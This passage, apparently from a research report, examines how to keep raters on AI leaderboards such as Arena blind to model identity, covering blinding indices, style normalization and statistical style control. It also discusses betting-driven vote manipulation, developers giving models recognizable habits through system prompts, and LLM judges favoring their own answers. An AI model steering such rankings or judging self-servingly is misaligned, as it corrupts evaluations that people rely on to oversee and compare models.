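Betting gives people a reason to steer votes even if they have no tie to an AI company. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells bot detection, describes a market on the betting site Polymarket about which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The outcome depends on Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on December 31. A rival site, Kalshi, checks the same ranking two hours earlier, according to the betting news site DeFi Rate. Both use the version without style adjustment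 and break ties in rank by the models' scores, so a very small lead can decide who gets paid.

Castle also tried to recognize models on Arena by repeatedly asking similar questions and reading the names shown after each vote. Gemini's and Claude's answers soon looked different, though this was a small, informal test. Castle acknowledges that neither this test nor the published simulations show what it would cost to manipulate Arena today.

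Something similar may already have happened on another platform. In June 2026, a burst of plays briefly took a song to the top of Spotify's daily US chart while Kalshi was offering bets on whether it would get there. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial plays and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid out. Nobody has publicly proved that a bettor was behind the fake plays. If a bettor tried this on Arena, the steered votes would only have to go undetected until the market settled.

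## Hiding names, filtering leaks and testing whether raters can guess

Defenses against malicious voters don't stop an honest rater from recognizing a model. The usual precautions against recognition remove names from everything around a response but leave its wording unchanged. To find out whether raters are still blind, a project has to ask them to guess the model, and few projects have done so.

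### Labels, order and files

A labeling project usually starts by replacing the models' names with neutral labels such as "Response A" and "Response B", but raters can still track a model whose label never changes. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Dysphonia Patient Education* compared sources of advice on voice disorders. The researchers removed all text formatting so that appearance wouldn't distinguish the sources, but apparently labeled ChatGPT's answers "Response A" throughout.

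Random order prevents this. For each of 60 scenarios, *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned the two systems' responses to A and B, and kept the assignments in a private key that was used only after the annotators had finished. Shuffling also keeps a habit of picking the first response from favoring one system. It doesn't change the text of the responses, so any clues to a system's identity remain.

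The key should record the exact responses as well as the models. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) describes a small public arena where visitors pick the sloppier of two AI texts, with names hidden and sides randomized. The arena's older votes don't identify the texts visitors saw, so the team can't link a vote to any feature of the writing, which also means nobody can check those votes for identity leaks.

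Names can also remain in the files that raters receive. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), an outside annotator used a form that omitted the name of the experimental condition and the results of an automatic first pass. The blinding was therefore "a property of the file and not of an instruction", which is a good standard because raters can't look at information the file doesn't contain. The surgeons in *ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis* likewise received booklets with uniform fonts and no model names or version numbers. If the responses are documents, the project also has to remove identifying details from filenames and from the hidden properties where office software records an author or program. On a live site, how fast each answer appears could be another clue.

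### Code names for unreleased models

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on April 30, gives the current rules for code-named models. Each unreleased model gets its own label and stays on the site until its rating stabilizes, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the results privately. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, so two unreleased models are never compared with each other.

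Voters who know a company's house style from its earlier models can recognize a new one despite its code name. Regular voters can also share what they notice about a code-named model and work out together who made it.

When a model tested before release becomes public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Comparing votes from before and after release could roughly test whether reputation affects ratings, since hardly anyone could have known the model by name or used it elsewhere before release. A jump in its rating afterward would suggest that its name or familiarity had helped, although the voters and their questions might also have changed.

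An older version of LMArena's rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, also allowed the site to hide the opponent's name in battle records it shared with a developer. Hiding the name made the records less useful for learning a rival's style, but a developer could get samples more easily by querying the rival's public model.

### Filters for responses that name their maker

Neutral labels don't hide a model's identity if its response reveals it. LMSYS therefore used keywords to remove conversations that contained a model name, such as GPT or Claude, or a company name, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The voter has already seen the name, but the vote doesn't count. The filter doesn't remove other clues to a model's identity. LMSYS's description of the filter doesn't give the number of votes removed or the effect on the ranking.

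A keyword filter also removes many conversations that don't reveal which model is answering. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centered models, dropped 789,812 of its 13.7 million chat training records because an assistant turn mentioned another model's name. The aim was to avoid teaching its models to call themselves by such names, but a judge confirmed only 27,120 of the dropped records (3.4%) as self-identification. The proportion among leaderboard votes may be very different, but a question about whether Claude or GPT writes better French would trigger the same kind of filter.

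For other chat data, the Jais team looked for a model's name next to a first-person cue and read the whole record before dropping it. A leaderboard could use the same two steps. It should also filter any reasoning it shows voters, because 84% of the confirmed cases were in the reasoning rather than the answer.

A filter for leaked names removes more battles from models that name themselves more often, which could distort the ranking if those battles differ from the rest. Arena lets developers choose a system prompt for their models, so a developer could instruct its model not to state its name. The developer could also use the prompt to give the model a recognizable habit.

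### Votes cast after names are shown

Arena doesn't count votes toward the ranking if they are cast after it reveals the models' names. After each vote it also draws two new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat, so the revealed names don't apply to the next pair. In a separate mode called Side by Side, visitors choose two models to compare by name. Arena keeps those votes for research but leaves them out of the ranking.

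These rules exclude the votes that names are most likely to have influenced, but voters still remember what they learned about each model's style from earlier reveals. If two models have been compared often enough in both modes, the difference between their anonymous results and the excluded, named ones would give a rough first estimate of how much names affect votes. The estimate would be rough because Side by Side visitors choose which models to compare and may ask different questions.

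### Choosing and instructing raters

A project can also recruit people who are unlikely to recognize a model. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, chose five hospital physicians with no experience of language models, partly to limit any existing preferences. In the first stage, the physicians put 25 real clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and a medical chatbot called OpenEvidence, and rated the answers knowing which model they were using. In the second, they rated answers to 25 new dilemmas without knowing the source. The researchers had collected answers from the same three models, added one human-written answer per dilemma, and given them all a similar layout, length and style.

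The median rating for the models' answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages, and ratings did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.90). This is only weak evidence that hiding the source makes no difference, because the questions changed between the stages and the physicians had conducted the conversations themselves only in the first. The team calculated that the study could reliably detect a difference of about half a point if ratings had a standard deviation of one point. Physicians new to chatbots may also have had few opinions about the models, so the result may not apply to raters who use chatbots daily.

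Excluding heavy chatbot users should lower the recognition rate, but it changes whose preferences the labels represent. Heavy users are a large part of a leaderboard's audience, and they may be better at noticing a chatbot's typical errors. Excluding employees of the competing companies is easier to justify.

Telling raters not to think about who wrote a response can't undo recognition, and it may raise a question they wouldn't otherwise have considered. It is probably better to say less. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, the researchers didn't tell evaluators that one answer in each pair came from a chatbot and the other from a cardiologist. Raters who don't know what is being compared have less reason to look for clues, although they may still notice them. Arena can't keep its voters similarly uninformed, because anyone can see its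 list of public models.

### What GDPval left in place

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work such as reports, spreadsheets and slides, gives an unusually candid account of incomplete blinding. For 220 tasks, experts from the relevant occupation saw the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and explained their rankings in detail. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The main result was how often each of seven models matched or beat a human professional. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 47.6%.

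The team removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style or content of the work. In a footnote, it acknowledges that experts might still have identified the models, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

Defects may also have revealed which model made a file. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs originally contained black squares, which the team later eliminated with a better prompt. If other models' files had no such squares, an expert who had seen a few could have learned to recognize GPT-5's work. But a client would object to black squares too, so the experts were right to mark down files that had them. Removing the squares to preserve blinding would have hidden a real difference in quality.

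It is hard to tell how much recognition affected the scores. The main comparison was with human work, so experts who distrusted AI would have scored every model lower if they could recognize AI work, even without knowing which model produced it. In comparisons among models, Claude's first place makes strong favoritism toward OpenAI unlikely, but smaller biases could have gone unnoticed. The experts' written explanations can't show how much recognition mattered, because people often omit or misstate their reasons. Asking the experts to guess the source after each comparison would have taken a few seconds and shown how many could identify it.

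### Asking raters to guess

Medical researchers sometimes test blinding by asking patients which treatment they think they received, although *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that most trials don't check. A labeling project can similarly ask raters which model they think wrote a response, with "don't know" as an option.

A common way to summarize the answers is Bang's blinding index, which dates from 2004:

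index = (correct − incorrect) / all answers, including "don't know"

Suppose raters see 100 responses from the invented model Alder and say whether Alder or Birch wrote each one. If 45 answers are correct, 25 are wrong and 30 are "don't know", the index is (45 − 25) / 100 = 0.20. It would be 1 if every answer were correct, 0 if correct and wrong answers balanced, and −1 if every answer were wrong. If raters who don't recognize the model guess each name equally often, their correct and wrong guesses cancel out, and the index equals the recognition rate, here 20%.

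With 100 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.36. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) reports that researchers often treat an index below 0.2 or 0.3 as successful blinding. The paper warns against relying on such cutoffs and recommends reporting the estimate with its uncertainty.

Researchers calculate the index separately for each treatment because people may favor one guess whichever treatment they received. In a 2010 acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, giving an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who had a sham version also guessed that it was real, giving an index of −0.81. The patients could hardly tell the two apart. Raters who attribute every polished answer to ChatGPT would produce the same pattern.

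Two other indices combine both groups in one number. The James index, from 1996, treats "don't know" as the best sign of blinding and equals 1 when blinding is perfect. The simple blinding index, from 2024, leaves out "don't know" answers. It is the share of people in the first group who guess the first treatment minus the share in the second group who make the same guess. In the acupuncture trial that is 100% − 90%, or about 0.10. When everyone has to guess, the index equals h − f in the earlier calculation of how much a reputation shifts a model's win rate.

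The three indices can give very different results, as these hypothetical examples from Muñoz Laguna and colleagues show. Each row describes two groups of 100 people who answered in the same way.

| Answers in each group | Bang | James | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 correct, 50 wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50 correct, 50 unsure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 15 correct, 85 unsure | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 100 wrong | −1 | 1 | −1 |

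Bang's index suits preference labeling best when there are two models. The James index indicates perfect blinding if every guess is wrong, even though the raters have told the two sources apart completely and only swapped their names. One rater of the therapy plans described earlier came close to this, with 1 correct guess out of 18. The simple index has the opposite weakness. In the third row, it reaches its maximum because of 15 people in each group, although the other 85% didn't know.

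People who answer "don't know" might be hiding a hunch, so some trials then ask them to guess. In a 1994 trial of a cholesterol drug, 246 people who had first said they didn't know agreed to guess. Of these, 124 were right, almost exactly half, so their first answer was apparently honest. A labeling project could ask its raters the same follow-up question.

One trial in the same review is closer to preference labeling. Cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by either an AI or a sonographer (a specialist in ultrasound) and guessed which they had seen. Bang's index was only 0.07 for the AI's work and 0.09 for the sonographers'. Blinding can therefore work well when the material leaves little room for personal style, which is rarely true of a chatbot's answer.

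### More than two candidate models

With more models to choose from, a lucky guess is less likely, so the same number of correct answers is stronger evidence of recognition. If there are m candidates and raters who don't recognize the model guess each one equally often, there will be one lucky guess for every m − 1 wrong ones. The recognition rate is then

index = share correct − share wrong / (m − 1)

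This is Bang's index when there are two candidates. The earlier example of 45 correct, 25 wrong and 30 unsure answers gives 0.20 with two candidates and 0.45 − 0.25 / 4, or about 0.39, with five.

Raters don't guess evenly, though, and many will name the most famous chatbot when in doubt. A statistic called kappa allows for this by comparing the share of correct guesses with the share that would be correct if guesses had nothing to do with the responses:

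kappa = (share correct − share expected) / (1 − share expected)

*Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia* notes that researchers often use kappa for this purpose, but that there is no established way to ask the question or analyze the answers.

Suppose Alder wrote half of the responses, and Birch and Cedar a quarter each. Raters name Alder 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. By chance, they would be right in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 45% of cases. If they are right in 50%, kappa is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. The formula that assumes even guessing would give 0.25, because it counts correct guesses as recognition even when raters name Alder only because it is well known.

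A project should also ask raters to guess the company separately from the exact model. A rater who knows that a response came from Anthropic but not which Claude wrote it would score badly on guessing the model, yet could still be influenced by the company's reputation.

### When a good answer prompts the right guess

In drug trials, patients who get better often conclude that they received the real drug. If the drug works, many of them are right, even though their recovery was the only clue. A high blinding index therefore doesn't prove that blinding failed. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, uses "unblinded" to mean more correct guesses, not broken blinding.

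The same thing can happen with chatbots. Suppose Alder's answer is better than Birch's in 60% of pairs. A rater who can't tell their styles apart, but has heard that Alder is the stronger model, assumes that whichever answer she prefers is Alder's. She is right in 60% of pairs and wrong in 40%, so the index is 0.20. Her votes depended only on quality, yet the index is the same as in the example where raters recognized Alder 20% of the time.

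Trials can reduce this problem by asking for guesses early, before the drug takes effect. A labeling project could ask after the first few lines, when the rater has seen the style but not the whole answer. However, asking about the source before the vote may make the rater think about reputation and so cause the bias the question is meant to detect. One solution is to draw two groups of raters at random from the same pool and have one group guess and the other vote. If the same raters have to do both, they should guess after voting and before seeing any names.

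Asking raters to explain their guesses also helps. "It used the headings that Alder always uses" suggests an identity leak, while "it was the better answer" does not. These explanations aren't fully reliable, since even raters who guess correctly can be wrong about which cues they used.

A project can also check the guesses against the votes by calculating the index separately for pairs in which the rater preferred Alder's answer and pairs in which she preferred the other. The rater in the example would score 1 in the first set and −1 in the second. Someone who thinks Alder is the weaker model and guesses accordingly would show the opposite pattern. If the index is clearly positive in both sets, raters must be recognizing Alder from something other than quality. Raters may still recognize Alder when the index isn't positive in both sets, because loyal fans who recognize it will seldom vote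 against it, leaving few correct guesses in the second set.

### A comparison in which blinding failed

In the preference study *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters could guess the source of the answers, though the study compared a chatbot with doctors rather than with another chatbot. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 70 real questions about medication that staff had sent to a German hospital's drug information center. Three physicians compared its answers with those of the center's doctors. The researchers had removed sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and randomly labeled the answers A and B.

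The physicians identified ChatGPT's answer in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 pairs, so Bang's index was at least 0.97 for each. Removing explicit statements had done almost nothing to hide which answer was ChatGPT's. Length may have been one clue, since ChatGPT's median answer was 186 words and the doctors' was 77, but the study didn't examine which features the physicians relied on. The three had also co-written the paper, so they knew what it was comparing.

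The physicians preferred the doctors' answer in 97% to 100% of pairs. Distrust of AI may have contributed, as the researchers acknowledge, but the answers also differed in quality. The physicians found factual errors in 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's answers and 6% to 17% of the doctors'. Because they almost always recognized the chatbot and almost always preferred the doctors, the data don't show how much each factor contributed. A guess check is much more informative when raters recognize only some of the responses.

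*Doctor AI?*, a 2024 pilot study, provides even weaker evidence. A clinician both rated answers and tried to identify which ones the AI wrote, but results from a single rater can't show how common recognition is.

### Dropping votes that show recognition

Discarding votes in which the rater recognized a model can introduce a new bias, because the responses that people recognize may differ in quality from the rest.

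Suppose Alder and Birch meet in 1,000 battles. In 300 of them, Alder answers in its usual thorough style. Voters recognize it but judge honestly, and it wins 70%. In the other 700, its answers are less typical, and it wins half. Alder wins 560 battles in total, which puts it about 42 rating points ahead of Birch. If the project drops the 300 battles in which voters recognized Alder, the two models come out equal, which hides a real advantage. If Alder had won those battles through loyalty alone, dropping them would have been correct, but the votes and guesses would look the same in both cases.

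Dropping only the votes with correct guesses is worse. The rater who assumes Alder wrote every answer she prefers will guess correctly exactly when Alder wins. If Alder wins 600 of her 1,000 votes, the project would delete all 600 wins and keep the 400 losses. Dropping every vote with a confident guess, right or wrong, avoids this distortion but loses more labels.

A project could instead remove all votes from raters who guess too well. Whether a vote stays then doesn't depend on the outcome of a particular battle, but the remaining raters will probably have less experience with chatbots. Some raters will also lose their votes by chance. Someone who guesses at random between two models has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right, so a project using that threshold would remove about 20 of every 1,000 such raters.

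It is safer to keep all the labels, choose the exclusion rule in advance and publish the results with and without the excluded votes. If the ranking hardly changes, recognition probably had little effect on it. If it changes a lot, the result depends on these votes, but readers can't tell from the comparison whether the rule removed bias or genuine preferences.

No project seems to have published such a comparison for preference labels, so there is no direct evidence that filtering out recognized responses makes the labels more accurate. Krichevsky and colleagues' data couldn't provide that evidence, because dropping every pair in which a physician recognized ChatGPT would leave only one of the 210 judgments.

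## Rewriting responses into a common style before rating

Some projects use style normalization, which gives all responses the same format, length or manner before anyone rates them, because discarding votes from raters who recognized a model can distort a ranking. Normalization removes many clues to a model's identity, but programs can often still identify which model wrote the original, and rewriting can damage an answer. No published study seems to have compared people's labels for the same pairs of chatbot responses before and after normalization.

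### Five methods, from light to heavy

Answers about hard-boiled eggs from the invented models Alder and Birch show what each method changes. Alder writes: "Great question! Hard-boiled eggs keep in the refrigerator for about one week. The same goes for peeled eggs. Throw out any eggs left at room temperature for more than two hours. Would you like some tips on peeling them?" It bolds "about one week" and formats the next two sentences as bullet points. Birch writes: "Hard-boiled eggs keep for about a week in the refrigerator, peeled or not. Throw out any that have been at room temperature for more than two hours."

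| Method | Alder's answer afterward | Identity cues that disappear | Content at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip formatting | The same words in plain text | Bold type, bullet points | Emphasis, and in longer answers the steps and tables |
| Match length | The three middle sentences only | Opening praise, closing offer | The offer of tips, and warnings if the cut is careless |
| Ask every model for plain text of at most 30 words | "Hard-boiled eggs keep for about one week in the refrigerator, peeled or unpeeled. Discard any left at room temperature for more than two hours." | Layout, length, most filler | Details the model drops to save space |
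| Paraphrase with one model | "Eat refrigerated hard-boiled eggs within a week, peeled or not, and discard any left out for over two hours." | Favorite words and sentence patterns | Qualifications such as "about" |
| Reduce to claims | "Refrigerated: about one week. Peeled: the same. Over two hours at room temperature: discard." | Nearly all wording and tone | Clarity, tone and reasoning |

Matching length by computer can remove facts. Birch's answer has 27 words and Alder's has 39. A program that cuts Alder's answer to 27 words ends it at "left at room temperature for", which loses the two-hour limit. An editor who removes the praise and the offer keeps all three facts in 29 words.

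Asking every model to write in the same format avoids the mistakes a rewriter could introduce, but raters then judge answers that ordinary users wouldn't get, and a model may lose only because it is bad at being brief. Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used this method when five models ranked one another's answers. He asked for concise plain text, then removed recognizable formatting and style markers where possible. He acknowledges that the common format may bias the results by affecting how well each model expresses itself.

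Paraphrasing can easily change meaning. The paraphrase in the table turns an estimate, "about one week," into a deadline, "within a week." Reducing the answers to lists of claims avoids that problem, but Alder's and Birch's lists are identical, so a careful rater would have to call it a tie even if one of the original answers was much easier to read.

In the earlier notation, a sincere rater compares the sum q + s + k for each response, where q is its quality, s the pleasure of its manner and k the effect of beliefs about its author. Perfect normalization would make k zero and replace each model's manner with a common one, worth r to the rater. She would then choose A if

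q′_A + r > q′_B + r

r cancels, so only quality matters. But q′ is the quality of the rewritten response, which may differ from q, the quality of the response the model wrote.

### How much identity survives

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite responses from their five chatbots, then retrained their classifier on the rewritten versions. It identified the right chatbot 91.4% of the time after paraphrasing and 91.8% after translation into Chinese, compared with about 97% for the originals. After summarization in one paragraph, its accuracy fell to 58.1%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

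The chatbots' favorite English words can't explain the translation result. The team concludes that the chatbots differ in what they say as well as how they say it. Layout and length may also have helped identify them, since the instructions for paraphrasing and translating didn't ask GPT-4o mini to change either. A one-paragraph summary removes most of the layout, so the accuracy that remained after summarizing is better evidence of differences in content.

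*ECHO* (2026) measured style and content clues separately, using a program that links anonymous peer reviews to submitted papers. When an AI paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English, the information from style fell from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, while the information from content barely changed (1.12 to 1.09 bits). The program's ten best guesses included the right paper for 63.4% of the original reviews and 49.7% of the paraphrased ones, compared with 5.3% by chance.

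Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing also gives human authors only partial protection from being identified. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the author. The table shows how often the models were right, using a range where the source reports both models' results together.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Paraphrased |
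|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished peer reviews | Both | 40.7–41.2% | 14.9–15.6% |
| Public peer reviews | Both | 20.8–23.5% | 14.8–15.2% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |

Research papers may have lost so little because their subject narrows down who could have written them. In a separate test on 34 papers, Opus 5.5 named two researchers likely to work on each paper's problem. When Opus 5.5 saw only five keywords, at least one of the two was an author for 12% of papers. When it saw the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. Chatbot responses to the same question share a subject, so the subject is much less useful for identifying which model wrote each one. The responses can still differ in their examples, caveats and positions.

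Repeated rewriting removes more of the signs of who or what wrote a text. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, put research ideas from people and from AI models through five rounds of summary and paraphrase. The best classifier's score for telling the two groups apart fell from 92.3 to 63.2 out of 100. Rewriting the ideas in simple language for nonexperts hid their origin best, but doing this to a technical answer would also remove details that experts need.

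Human readers may be easier to blind than these programs, since a rater who knows Alder by its bullet points has probably never seen its answers paraphrased. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research proposals by experts and by an AI system. They gave both the same template, then had a language model rewrite every proposal in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI's proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

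That result is encouraging, but the rewriting may not fully explain it, because people often do little better than chance at distinguishing AI from human scientific writing even without rewriting. Length also remained a possible clue, since the AI's proposals averaged 1,186 words and the experts' averaged 902.

### Disguising answers from LLM judges

LLM judges are convenient for testing whether hiding authorship reduces bias, because they tend to favor their own answers and can compare thousands of pairs. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, with a short reason for each choice. The models then judged their own answers against those of other models. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, so that choosing its own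 was clearly an error.

Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize it and, when that answer was wrong, more likely to choose the correct one. With four additional judges, self-recognition fell by 1 to 3 percentage points and accuracy in these cases rose by 3 to 7. The improvement was limited, since three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

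Worse writing doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The same word swaps had much less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers. Thirty people also made 2,500 blind comparisons between original and altered answers, which showed no detectable difference in quality.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers sounded like the judge. Judges recognized their own answers more often and preferred their own wrong answers more than they had before any rewriting, although the researchers had expected the bias to shrink further. They attribute this to judges relying on content when they can't use style, and so picking the answer they agree with.

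Another experiment suggests that style and agreement both matter. The researchers swapped the reasons so that the judge saw the competitor's correct option with a reason in the judge's own words. The three stronger judges, but not the two weaker ones, then chose the correct option more often, apparently because they preferred their own writing.

A labeling project would normally have an outside model rewrite both responses. Mahbub and Feng did not test this, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Beyond the Surface*. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in an "attractive" or a humorous style, and measured how much higher a judge model scored its own win rate than outside models did. For a pair of Llama models, the attractive style reduced this gap from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the smaller model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the larger.

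The two studies probably got different results because they used different tasks as well as different rewriters. The multiple-choice answers always contradicted each other, so a judge could easily find the one it agreed with. The Llama models answered open-ended requests, where both answers are more likely to be good.

Neither result transfers directly to human raters, who aren't judging their own answers. Mahbub and Feng couldn't spot the replaced words themselves, and swapping two words is unlikely to stop a rater from recognizing a chatbot by its headings or cheerful opening.

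Something like the return of self-preference may also occur in human raters. A rater may know that one company's chatbot tends to refuse medical questions or to present both sides of every dispute, and these habits survive paraphrasing. But if she chooses an answer only because she agrees with its content, the source hasn't biased her vote. She may still be wrong about the facts, and rewriting the responses can't correct that.

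### What the rewriter adds and removes

A language model that rewrites every response replaces the original house styles with its own. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve 300 personal stories while preserving their meaning. For each of the 13 style features he measured, all three models shifted the stories in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

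Asking the models simply to rewrite the stories had almost the same effect. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by only 32%. The choice of rewriter mattered more, since Gemini's changes were about 2.4 times as large as GPT's.

Normalization is meant to produce a shared style, so these changes are harmful only if they affect some responses more than others, which they probably do. In van Nuenen's data, contractions dropped sharply in transcribed speech but changed little in written recollections that were already formal. A rewriter may similarly change a chatty model's responses more than a formal model's. If the rewriter is one of the models being compared, its responses may change least, so a model outside the comparison is a safer choice.

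Rewriting can weaken reasoning as well as tone. The rewritten stories used words such as "because" and "therefore" less often than the originals, even when the models were told to preserve the author's voice. The rewrites still scored as close in meaning to the originals on an automated measure, averaging 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. That measure is too coarse to guarantee that a rewrite kept every fact. Changing "two hours" to "four hours" in the egg answers might hardly affect the score.

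Rewriters can also leave traces that raters notice. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) compared several rewriting methods and found that two often inserted placeholders such as "[Your Name]". Because these might tip off annotators, the team repeated its analysis without the affected texts.

Rewriting errors matter most when they affect one model's responses more than the other's. Suppose Alder wins 60% of its comparisons with Birch, and raters always reject a spoiled response if the other is sound. If the rewriter spoils 2% of each model's responses, Alder's win rate falls only to 59.6%. If it spoils 5% of Alder's responses, perhaps because they are more technical, but only 1% of Birch's, Alder's win rate falls to 57.4%. This lowers Alder's rating by about 19 points, a larger effect than that of many of the biases normalization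 is meant to remove.

People can check for such errors, but it takes time. In Si and colleagues' study, the first author compared every rewritten human proposal with its original. This was manageable because there were only 49, but a preference dataset can contain tens of thousands of pairs.

A developer who trains a reward model must also choose whether to pair the labels with the original or the rewritten responses. Raters saw the rewritten versions, but a reward model trained on them learns little about the styles it will later have to score. Training on the originals includes those styles, but a label may be wrong for them, for example if the rewriter removed the sentence that made an answer confusing.

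### The case for leaving responses alone

People use chatbots' original answers, not rewritten ones, so a ranking of rewritten text may not predict which chatbot they would prefer. This is a reason to leave style untouched, as GDPval did. A comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o that removed the warmth from both models' answers would have hidden the difference users complained about.

Responses with more formatting also tend to win more votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,113 battles on Compar:IA, a French site similar to Arena. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning in conversations with one question, but only 7% higher odds in longer conversations. These are correlations, so removing bold text might not change the results by as much. Removing it could also make the answer harder for readers to find.

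Rewriting can also hide a model's poor writing. Human raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had improved, and tended to find the improved versions clearer and more exciting. If a project has the same skilled editor rewrite every model's responses, a model that writes confusing answers gains the most, and raters no longer see a weakness that its users would face.

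A project can rate style separately by having one group of raters compare the rewritten responses for accuracy and completeness, and another compare the originals for clarity and tone. People seem able to judge some qualities apart from others. In the scientific-writing study, raters broadly favored the improved texts for clarity but disagreed about which versions seemed more trustworthy and authentic.

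Someone still has to decide how much each score should count. In Si and colleagues' reviews, overall scores correlated strongly with excitement scores (0.85) but almost not at all with feasibility scores (0.10), so weighting the two equally would produce a different ranking from the reviewers' overall scores. Rating style separately also doesn't blind the raters who see the original answers, so their tone scores may still depend on which company's model they think wrote each answer.

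### The missing test on human labels

To learn how normalization affects preference labels, researchers would have to show some raters the original pair of responses and others the normalized pair. Si and colleagues collected expert ratings only for normalized proposals, so their study can't show how the rewriting affected those ratings. Mahbub and Feng's human raters saw both versions, but they compared each answer with an altered copy of itself that differed by only two words.

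The closest evidence comes from *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), which compared people's preferences when they read responses with their preferences when they heard them. The researchers took 100 prompts with two chatbot responses each and randomly assigned 94 people either to read the responses or to hear a synthetic voice read them aloud. About nine people in each group rated each response, and the response with the higher average rating counted as the group's preference. The two groups preferred the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce.

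Each group's average ratings were fairly reliable, so random disagreement between individuals is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Agreement was higher where the two responses' ratings were further apart. Length was also less of an advantage when people heard the responses. Presentation can therefore change many labels even when the wording stays the same. But listening changes the pace and adds a voice as well as hiding the layout, so the result doesn't predict what would happen if people read both versions.

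Even a direct test would be hard to interpret if it only counted changed labels. Suppose Alder wins 58% of comparisons before rewriting and 52% after. The six-point drop could be due to removing the influence of Alder's reputation, removing a style that readers enjoy, or losing useful content in the rewrite. Asking a separate group of raters to guess the source of each version would show whether recognition had fallen, but not whether the new labels were better.

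Questions with a known correct answer would help test whether rewriting removes bias without damaging the content. If it does, raters should choose the correct response more often, especially when the wrong one comes from a famous model. Suppose they are right 70% of the time with the originals and 75% with the rewritten versions. With about 1,250 independent judgments of each version, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

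## Detecting and correcting style and source effects after rating

A project can estimate how much style affected the votes after rating, instead of rewriting responses beforehand. This works for features that vary from one response to the next, such as length. It fails for a constant advantage that raters give to a company they recognize, because that advantage has the same effect on the votes as higher quality.

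### Style can win votes without recognition

In *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 deliberately write some answers that were too short, some with grammatical mistakes and some with factual errors. Raters judged the answers with factual errors more favorably than the short or ungrammatical ones. GPT-4 wrote all the answers, so loyalty to a company can't explain the result. A very short answer may deserve a low rating, but preferring a false answer to an ungrammatical one is harder to justify. Raters can see bad grammar at a glance, but to catch a factual error they have to know the facts or look them up.

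Wu and Aji also had LLM judges and crowd workers rate different aspects of an answer separately, including accuracy. This made the LLM judges better at penalizing factual errors but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' ratings. Asking people to set style aside is therefore unreliable, which is one reason to adjust the votes statistically.

### Adding style to the rating formula

Arena's adjustment, called style control, dates from 2024 and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains how it works. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model makes the logarithm of the odds that model i beats model j equal to the difference in their scores. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two responses:

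ln [ P / (1 − P) ] = b_i − b_j + g × z

Here z measures how much more of some feature model i's response has than its opponent's, and g is the effect of that feature on votes. Arena estimates g and the models' scores from the same votes, and g is the same for every model. Arena began with four features (length, headers, bold text and lists), each with its own g and z.

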